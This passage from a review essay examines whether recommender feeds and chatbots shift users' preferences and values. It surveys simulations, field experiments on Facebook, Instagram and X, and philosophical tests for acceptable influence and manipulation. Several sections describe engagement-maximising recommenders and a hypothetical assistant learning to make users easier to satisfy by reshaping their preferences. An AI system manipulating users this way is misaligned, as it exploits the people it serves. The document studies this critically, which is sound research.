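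It is harder than these accounts suggest to establish how much of the narrowing comes from the recommender. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They tested eight recommenders, retraining each every month. Simulated users took a recommended item with a fixed probability, which the team varied from 0 to 1 between runs, and otherwise chose for themselves.

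At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations often had more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm. But each person's consumption became less varied over time, however much they relied on recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

The decline also occurred when users never took a recommendation, so the recommender cannot have caused it there. The way the simulation modelled independent choice is a more likely cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of the items they considered were generally popular, 40% came from their own past choices and 20% were new to them, so habit and popularity could narrow their consumption without recommendations. The recommenders had a clearer effect on Amazon demand as a whole. With one recommender, the concentration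 of demand was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did, on a scale from 0 (all items sell equally) towards 1 (a few items account for nearly all sales).

Feedback can also lead a recommender to show less of a type of content. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, addresses a conflict in the evidence. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan or conspiratorial content, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach such content by other routes. In the paper's simulation, users choose items by how much they value them, and the system can learn to recommend extreme content less. A simulation in which users click on whatever appears will exaggerate the effect of any feedback loop.

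### From clicks to values

All these models describe preferences in the narrow sense, and some define them very loosely. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so a polarised user in their simulation is one who has become more likely to click on posts from one side. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their preference vector reflects momentary behaviour and does not capture long-term preferences. Values are broader than a taste for a topic and usually change more slowly.

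A shift in clicks therefore does not show a shift in values. Suppose a woman's feed starts to include stories about burglaries, and over a few months her probability of clicking on them rises from 0.2 to 0.5. She may have become curious about one case or got used to the format. Or she may have come to believe that burglary is increasing in her area, so her existing concern for security now leads her to read different things. None of these explanations requires a change in how important security is to her compared with her other values.

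To detect whether a recommender has changed people's values, researchers would have to give them a questionnaire such as the PVQ before and after they use the feed, compare them with a group that saw a different feed, and check whether any difference lasted. They would also need many participants, because scores for single values are noisy and any effect of a feed is probably small.

Values can change, however, as they did among Finnish students after 11 September. A feed that persuaded someone over several years that the world was dangerous might have a similar effect. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the simulations cannot test it because their users have no values that could change.

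A platform's estimate of someone's values could change much more easily. If the platform infers values from clicks, the woman's clicks on burglary stories will raise her estimated score for security. A value-ranked feed will then show her more posts about security, and her clicks on those will raise the estimate again, even if she would answer the questionnaire as before. Weights that users set themselves, with a questionnaire or sliders, avoid this loop because clicks do not change them. A fixed formula like the one Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used also does not maximise a long-term reward, so it is not optimised to make users easier to satisfy. Exposure may still change preferences, since someone who asks for more posts about tradition will see more of them and may come to like them more.

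## What experiments show about feeds, chatbots and users' views

Simulated users change in whatever way their designers have programmed. To learn how real people respond, researchers run field experiments. They randomly assign users to different versions of a feed for days or months, then compare the groups' survey answers and behaviour. Because the assignment is random, the feed probably caused any difference too large to be a coincidence.

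The main experiments took place in the United States and mostly measured political attitudes. A common outcome is affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one. Researchers measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). To compare questions with different scales, they also express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. An effect of 0.1 SD would typically move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

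### Removing the algorithm from Facebook and Instagram

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics from American universities to run several experiments on adult users who had agreed to take part. Three of the experiments changed participants' feeds for three months around the US presidential election.

A team led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan gave some participants on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the others kept their usual engagement feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Participants with the engagement feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election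 Study* (2023). The chronological feed therefore cut participants' time by about a fifth, and some of the time saved went to competitors such as TikTok and YouTube.

On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feed, but 43% less uncivil content. Users of the two feeds did not differ significantly in political knowledge, positions on issues or affective polarisation. Perhaps the changes in content had opposing effects, with more unreliable posts raising hostility and less uncivil content lowering it. The experiment made these changes together, so it cannot separate their effects.

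Two other experiments on Facebook made narrower changes. One removed posts that other users had reshared, which cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, but their polarisation did not change significantly.

The other experiment tested the idea that people become more extreme by hearing mostly from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) moved down all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a participant's political leaning. Among the 23,377 participants, these sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw and 53.7% of what the control group saw. Most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning, so the treated group heard only a little more from the other side. They also engaged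 with a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims.

The same project removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports no detectable effects on political knowledge or polarisation among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Most presidential advertisements had targeted the party's own supporters, who had little room to move further in its direction.

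An experiment that finds no detectable effect may have missed a small one. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each of their eight measures, and the chronological-feed experiment could detect effects on affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 SD. These are fairly tight limits on the effect of changing one person's feed for a few months.

These experiments show much less about social media as a whole. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, lists several explanations that the researchers proposed. Three months may be too short, especially during an election in which most people have made up their minds. People with a chronological feed also kept seeing posts by friends whose own feeds were still ranked. And political posts made up only 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed.

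Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, objected to the studies' timing. She told Stars and Stripes (2023) that many users had already joined enormous groups, whose posts would also fill a chronological feed. Meta had also taken some of its most aggressive measures against extreme posts before the election, so the control group's engagement feed was probably milder than usual. Michael Wagner, the academic who assessed the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta's influence over the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence.

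### Switching the algorithm on at X

The Meta experiments tested the effect of removing something from an engagement feed that people were already used to. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested moving users both onto and off such a feed, without the company's involvement. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and the "For you" feed. About three-quarters of the participants had been using "For you" and the rest the chronological feed. The researchers paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for an average of seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

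Among people who started with the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the engagement feed with those who didn't. Among people who started with the engagement feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who didn't. The table shows the differences in percentage points. Every difference in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is.

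| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

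With all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved people's answers 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. Switching the algorithm on or off did not detectably change which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards the parties.

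To see what the algorithm promoted, the team used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the engagement feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. On average, people still saw more liberal than conservative posts after switching the algorithm on. The algorithm also favoured political activists and cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. People's views changed with a modest change in the balance of conservative and liberal posts, though the shift from news organisations to activists may also have contributed.

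### The role of followed accounts

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off did not move people back because of the accounts they had followed while it was on. An engagement feed introduces users to accounts they don't yet follow, and some users then follow them. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so it still includes these new ones after the user turns the algorithm off.

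Suppose all accounts post equally often, and a woman follows 100 of them, 15 of which are conservative. Her chronological feed is then 15% conservative. She switches to the engagement feed and follows 12 more conservative accounts that it recommends. When she switches back, the recommendations stop but she still follows those 12 accounts, so about 24% of her chronological feed is now conservative (27 of 112 accounts).

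The experiment measured an effect of about this size in the chronological feeds that participants saw, or would have seen, at the end. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these feeds was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for those who had switched to the engagement feed than for those who had not. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on which kinds of account people followed.

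This account may reconcile the results from X and Meta. Most Facebook users in 2020 had already chosen their friends, pages and groups with the help of an algorithm, and a chronological feed kept those choices. The account would also explain why leaving a platform might have an effect that turning off its algorithm does not. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), a team led by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow had some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivate their accounts for six weeks. As Gauthier and colleagues note, leaving Facebook reduced participants' self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

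The explanation is still partly conjecture, because nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence comes from two different groups, and the people who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The results held after the team adjusted for such differences, but people who change a default setting may also react differently to new content in ways the survey didn't measure.

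New follows also explain an effect's persistence better than its start. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, about half the change in views of Zelensky, so some of the persuasion probably came directly from posts that the engagement feed inserted. The rightward shift occurred on one platform at one time, and an algorithm that favoured other content might shift users' views in another direction or not at all.

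### Moving hostile posts up and down

Replacing an engagement feed with a chronological one changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), the preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2025. During the 2024 election campaign, they recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X, and 1,256 of them completed the study.

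A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as divisive if it had at least four. Before the intervention, such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. After three days without changes, a browser extension re-ranked the feeds for seven days.

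The study consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed divisive posts far down the feed, so participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added divisive posts that matched the participant's political side, which raised exposure by 23%. People who saw fewer divisive posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, while those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs.

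Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. But the two separate experiments found effects in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which makes coincidence less likely. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no change to their experience on X, which means that few probably guessed the purpose and answered accordingly. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of growth in American affective polarisation.

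Participants also rated their emotions in short surveys inside the feed. On a scale from 0 to 100, anger was about 5 points lower among people who saw fewer divisive posts and 5 points higher among those who saw more. Sadness changed in the same way by about 4 points. These differences were gone in the survey taken after the experiment, but the difference in feelings about the other party remained.

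The preprint reports no significant effects on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, but the experiment had too few participants to settle whether a platform could demote divisive posts without losing engagement. Participants shown extra divisive posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. Those shown fewer divisive posts reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in their control group. Piccardi and colleagues expect any true effect to be small, but a platform is unlikely to consider a doubling of the repost rate small.

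### Five rankers over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative feed rankers for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Each ranker worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, and the 9,386 participants either used one of the rankers or were in the control group. Three of the rankers won a competition among researchers. The organisers chose the other two, which use experimental classifiers made by Google's Jigsaw unit and were partly funded by Jigsaw.

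| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
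| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted articles on topics of interest to the user, from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 SD |

The index combined thermometer ratings with how comfortable people would be having friends from the other party. Across all five rankers, it fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. All five estimates were in the same direction, and the differences between rankers were too small to say which works best.

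This figure measures something different from the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X, although Stray and colleagues call the two similar. Piccardi and colleagues reported only warmth towards the other party. In the longer experiment, the 1.5 degrees combine people's increased warmth towards the other party with their decreased warmth towards their own, so warmth towards the other party must have risen by less than 1.5 degrees. Someone who wants citizens to respect their opponents may care which change was larger.

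The rankers reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. The team does not know why. If X ranked its feed to maximise viewing time, almost any change should have reduced that time, so the increase suggests that a platform can sometimes increase use and reduce hostility at the same time. But users also reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 SD), mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post by the leader of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests that the team had not tested the rankers enough with users, or that news about the other side is unpleasant to read.

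General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support for political violence, empathy with the other party and well-being did not change significantly. Neither did knowledge of the news, even with the ranker that added news.

The experiment's great advantage is its length, but the later evidence is weaker because only a small fraction of those who joined answered the January survey. The researchers collected 16,823 survey responses at sign-up, 5,700 just before the election and 3,739 in January, though people who dropped out did not differ significantly from the rest. Three of the rankers started late because of technical problems.

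The Prosocial Ranking Challenge attributes the difference between its results and Meta's to the algorithms. Its rankers chose posts for their potential to bridge divisions, whereas Meta's experiments used chronological order, fewer reshares or less content from users' own side. Statistical precision also explains part of the difference. The rankers' average effect of 0.027 SD is just below the smallest effect that Meta's chronological-feed experiment could reliably detect, so that experiment could have missed a change of that size.

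Stray and colleagues think the effects would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed. Their extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing. Users who become less hostile might also share fewer hostile posts with friends, and politicians and journalists might write differently if constructive posts got more attention. All of this is plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals cannot test it, because their friends and the people who write the posts behave as before.

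### Hiding toxic posts

These rankers promoted values the researchers had chosen, such as civility and understanding between parties. Another experiment suggests that such choices can harm users in unexpected ways. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used an extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. A classifier estimated the share of readers who would call a text rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave the discussion, and the extension hid anything scoring above 0.33.

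Of 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 used the extension and completed the survey after six weeks. Some took part during the 2024 election campaign and others in the summer of 2025. For some people in the control group, the extension hid a similar amount of content at random, which let the researchers separate the effect of hiding toxic posts from the effect of hiding posts in general.

The researchers measured symptoms with two standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. A combined index of symptoms rose by 0.15 SD among people whose feeds had toxic posts hidden. Anxiety scores rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression scores by 1.0 out of 27. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12.1 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect.

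Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think hiding insulting posts also reduced people's social contact. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary users, and was close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. Most of the hidden political posts with an identifiable side came from the user's own side. Someone who reads a friend's rude post about an election at least learns what that friend is thinking about. People also rated themselves less favourably compared with others, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

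The finding needs replication. More than half of those who enrolled are missing from the analysis, though the treatment did not affect who dropped out. The researchers added the questions about loneliness only after the first group had finished its six weeks, so the loneliness result is based on fewer people. The larger ranking experiment found no significant effect on well-being, but its rankers mostly moved or replaced posts and did not target every toxic one. In the experiment on divisive posts, people who saw fewer of them felt less angry while scrolling, but someone who feels less angry in the moment could also feel lonelier over the following weeks. The Warwick paper leaves political attitudes to a separate study, so it does not show whether the same people also became less hostile to the other party.

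### What would count as evidence about chatbots

Studies of chatbots need to distinguish changes in what people write from changes in what they think. People who let a language model rewrite their comments may appear to have changed their values when they have only accepted polite wording.

When a writing assistant suggests sentences that favour one side of an argument, some users will accept them to save time, and others may be persuaded by them. An experiment can distinguish persuasion from mere acceptance by randomly assigning people an assistant whose suggestions support a position, one whose suggestions oppose it, or no assistant. Independent readers judge the finished texts, and the writers state their own opinions in a separate survey. If the texts differ between groups but the opinions do not, the assistant has changed only the writing. Another survey some weeks later would show whether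 any change of opinion lasts.

Experiments on persuasion in conversation need the same follow-up, and a control group that talks to a chatbot about something unrelated. Without that group, a change in views might come from thinking about the issue for ten minutes rather than from the chatbot. The choice of outcome measure also matters, because someone may give money to a charity after a conversation without caring more about other people's welfare in general.

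Records of real conversations can show how often a chatbot passes moral judgement on a user's partner, for example, or tells the user which goal to put first. They cannot show what the user would have thought without the advice, because there is no comparison group. Tests of sycophancy that count how often a model agrees with people also cannot show whether the agreement changes users' views, since a user may ignore it or already hold the view firmly.

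In the X experiment, the algorithm's influence may have lasted because people had followed new accounts. A chatbot with memory could have a similar effect if it recorded an opinion it had helped to form and then tailored later answers to it. Experiments could also measure this, but only if they kept the chatbot's memory between conversations.

### From attitudes to values

None of these feed experiments reports whether the importance users gave to Schwartz's values changed. They measured attitudes towards parties, policies and people, behaviour such as following and reposting, and emotions or symptoms. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave the PVQ to people whose feeds they re-ranked, but only to find out which values to promote.

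The policy priorities in the X experiment come closest to values, but someone who ranks crime higher, like the woman who clicked on burglary stories, may only have come to believe that crime is rising. Warmer feelings towards the other party are just as ambiguous, because they could reflect greater tolerance or just a week without reminders that some of its supporters are rude.

Attitude studies can still provide indirect evidence of changes in values. Values apply across many situations, so an increase in tolerance should improve feelings towards religious minorities and foreigners as well as towards the other party. The small rise in general trust in the ranking experiment is the kind of wider effect to look for, although trust is a belief about how other people behave rather than a value. If attitudes changed on only one issue, a change in values would be an unlikely explanation. Changes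 on several issues would not be enough to show that values had changed, because a feed could supply separate arguments about each.

Researchers could test for a change in values directly by giving people the PVQ before and after an experiment, then check the results against Schwartz's value circle. If a feed made security more important to people, conformity and tradition should tend to rise too, while self-direction and stimulation should tend to fall. A chance fluctuation in one score would be unlikely to produce the whole pattern.

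Such a test would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment with a single survey at the end needs roughly this many people in each of two groups:

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.12 SD, like the change in political opinions on X, requires an n of about 1,100. An effect of 0.03 SD, close to the average for the five rankers, requires about 17,400. Noise in the questionnaire raises that second figure to nearly 30,000 for the least reliably measured of the 19 values, which has a reliability of 0.59. Having participants also answer the questionnaire before the experiment reduces n, and so does using Schwartz's four groups of values instead of 19 separate scores.

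Values usually change slowly, so a few months of using a feed could well shift them by less than 0.03 SD. An experiment the size of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could rule out a large effect on users' values within half a year, but it would probably miss a small one, including one that added up over ten years of daily use.

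## Telling acceptable from unacceptable changes in values

People's values change for many acceptable reasons. A teacher may persuade a pupil to care about fairness, and a friend or a good argument may persuade an adult. Some institutions change values on purpose. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desires through habit, and democratic theorists who regard developing tolerance as a central task of institutions.

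A ban on all influence would also rule out useful software. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system that orders maths exercises to help students learn faster works only by changing what the students believe. Designers therefore need a way to separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, and researchers have proposed several tests.

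An invented case helps to compare them. Martin is 24 when he joins a social network. He cares most about his friends and very little about status. Over two years, his feed shows him more and more posts about promotions, expensive watches and other people's salaries, and he clicks on them more often. By the end, power and achievement rank near the top of his value profile. He works most evenings, seldom sees his friends and says he is happy with his priorities. In this example, the feed caused all these changes, although no experiment has yet shown that a feed can change someone's values so much.

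### Distance from a safe shift

In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", preference changes that designers agree to treat as unproblematic, rather than define a good change. They then measure how far the changes under a given recommender depart from these safe shifts. A large departure calls for investigation but may turn out to be harmless.

They propose two kinds of safe shift. The simpler one is no change at all, so that users keep their initial preferences. The other is a "natural" shift, ideally the way someone's preferences would develop if they could take in all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can observe such a person, so the team uses the preferences people would develop under a recommender that shows items at random. The distance is:

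D = Σ (expected engagement under induced preferences − expected engagement under safe preferences)

The sum runs over all rounds, and both terms cover only the items the user picks from the feed being tested. Suppose Martin's liking for posts about status rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and would have risen to 0.4 under a random feed. Each status post he picks at the end then adds 0.7 to the distance from his initial preferences and 0.5 to the distance from the natural shift. His declining interest in posts about friends adds nothing if he no longer picks any, so the formula can miss that change.

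In the earlier ten-round example, showing topic B every time brings 7.2 expected clicks. Under the user's initial preferences, the same ten posts would bring 10 × 0.5 = 5.0, so the distance D is 7.2 − 5.0 = 2.2. Showing topic A every time brings 6.0 expected clicks and leaves the user's preferences unchanged, so its distance is 0. If the designer subtracts λ × D from the expected clicks, A scores higher than B when 7.2 − 2.2λ is less than 6.0, or when λ exceeds about 0.55.

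The choice of baseline affects the result. A random recommender would show B in about half the rounds and raise the user's interest half as fast. The ten B posts would get about 6.1 clicks under those natural preferences. The distance falls to 1.1, so λ has to be twice as large before A scores higher than B.

In their simulation, Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders to maximise the sum of three scores for the items users picked: engagement under the users' current, initial and natural preferences. The table compares this with maximising engagement under current preferences alone.

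| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| One step at a time, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| One step at a time, all three scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

The long-horizon system that maximised engagement came to serve items that users would originally have found worthless. Adding the other two scores largely prevented this and reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree. In the ten-round example, weighting the three scores equally would not be enough, because always showing B would still win by 18.3 to 18.0.

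On a real platform, nobody can observe preferences directly, so designers would have to estimate them with a model trained on past choices. When the team tried this, the model ranked the recommenders in the right order but overestimated the total for the worst one, an engagement-only system, giving 7.17 when the true total was 3.36.

### The lack of a neutral feed

A random feed reflects whatever is posted on the platform. If half the posts on Martin's network are about money and success, a random selection would also make him more devoted to status, and that part of the change would count as natural. Carroll and colleagues raise the same problem for politics, since users might drift to the left or right, or become more polarised, without any recommender. They also list other possible baselines, including a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. A chronological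 feed is hardly neutral either, because it shows posts from accounts that people followed on an algorithm's advice, as in the X experiment.

Philosophers have had a similar debate about nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. For example, patients are more likely to agree to an operation if a surgeon describes it as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, some defenders of nudges argue that deliberately framing a choice is not manipulative, because it is often impossible to present one without steering people in some direction. This argument does not excuse Martin's feed, because a designer who can't avoid influencing users can still avoid doing so through envy, just as the surgeon could give both figures.

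A baseline remains useful for comparing two versions of a feed on the same platform. The comparison can show that one version moves users twice as far towards valuing status as the other, which is important to know even if neither version is neutral. But it doesn't show whether users welcome the change.

### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin (2022) make this objection in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they change. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. Meta-preferences can also concern future tastes. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and would presumably welcome a recommender that changed his taste. Penalising every departure from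 his initial tastes would penalise this help.

People also have preferences about what causes their preferences to change, which Ashton and Franklin call preference-change preferences. Martin might have been glad to become more ambitious by working with a colleague he admired, but object to becoming more ambitious by envying strangers. On this view, the feed's influence is acceptable only if he wanted to care more about status and did not mind a feed causing that change.

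A philosophical precursor of this idea is Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires about which desires to have. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) uses this distinction to explain what it means for people to be true to themselves. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but on reflection she does not endorse that desire and would rather be a painter.

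Brown adds that people partly construct such desires. The lawyer may have become dissatisfied only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in that job. Martin may have had no view about status until he saw posts about it in his feed, in which case his earlier meta-preferences can't determine whether the change was acceptable. Brown thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves by making them question who they are. But users who don't know why they see a post may draw the wrong conclusion. Martin could take a feed full of salaries as evidence that he is ambitious, when the system has only generalised from a few idle clicks.

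A recommender can also change people's meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could first alter what people want to want and then change their preferences in a way that appears legitimate. They reply that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness may change both. Two years of daily scrolling fall somewhere between these cases, but nobody has measured how much they change meta-preferences.

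Even asking people about their meta-preferences can influence their answers. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often construct preferences while answering, so the wording and order of questions affect the result. A platform could record Martin's wishes when he joins, before the feed has influenced him, but it would then be holding him at 40 to what he wanted at 24.

### Which self should judge

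*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), examines this conflict between earlier and later selves. In its opening example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about health might work better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

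A Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making, has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues make the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. The same step may therefore score well under one θ and badly under another, and the designer has to choose which θ to use for scoring.

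In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first showing at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each further showing at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is 0 after two showings and +100 after three. The team compared eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Encourages the system to make people easier to satisfy |
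| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can block a legitimate change of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Cannot aim for anything better than the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that the system leaves the natural course unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
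| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

The real-time objective favours Martin's status feed if his later enjoyment outweighs his initial dislike, and the final objective favours it because he ends up satisfied. The initial objective counts against it. But serving people's initial wishes does not always protect them from unwelcome change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. If an assistant helps him become one, he will come to hate the life, but an assistant that still serves his original ambition will keep urging him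 on.

ParetoUD is the team's own proposal. It allows a policy only if every reachable self finds it at least as good as inaction:

Expected reward under θ with the system ≥ expected reward under θ with inaction, for every θ

Suppose inaction scores 0 for both the early and the late Martin. The status feed scores −3 for the early Martin and +5 for the late one, so it fails. A feed with occasional career advice scores +1 and +2, so it passes. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy scores higher for one self without scoring lower for another.

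Under this cautious rule, an objection from any one of a person's possible selves is enough to rule something out. The rule could reject accurate articles about vaccines because Bob would hate them if he became a conspiracy theorist, even if he never does.

All eight objectives share a deeper problem. Carroll and colleagues show that people's intuitions can reverse when the story changes but the numbers stay the same. The scores of −3 and +5 could also describe a selfish man whose feed slowly makes him generous. Many people would approve of that change and disapprove of Martin's, but the objectives treat the two men alike unless the designer privileges one set of preferences. The team is still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

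### When influence is manipulation

The scores also leave out how the feed changed Martin. Long talks with a mentor and a stream of posts aimed at his insecurities could lead him to the same priorities, and most people would object only to the posts. People usually call this objectionable kind of influence manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

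As in the ten-round example, a feed trained to maximise clicks over several months has an incentive to give Martin a taste for status if that makes him click more. But a system can also influence people without such an incentive, by chance or by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

Intent is harder to apply to software. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't claim that the system has a mind. A feed that scores each post only by the reactions it predicts makes no plan to change anyone, so by this criterion it could transform Martin's priorities without manipulating him.

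Intention matters greatly in some philosophical accounts of manipulation, such as Robert Noggle's, which Werner (2024) discusses in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. For AI, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intention from what the designers or users intended, from the purpose of the product, or from its foreseeable effects. Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, requires only that the manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it. This fits recommenders well, because a company that wants more viewing time, sees its users becoming preoccupied with status and carries on regardless is reckless in this sense.

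Covertness is the most disputed element. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Their article *Online Manipulation* (2019) includes the case of advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers. Martin knows that software selects his posts but not that they are changing what he cares about, so the influence is covert. Whether it exploits a vulnerability depends, for example, on whether the feed shows him more salaries after he has failed to get a job.

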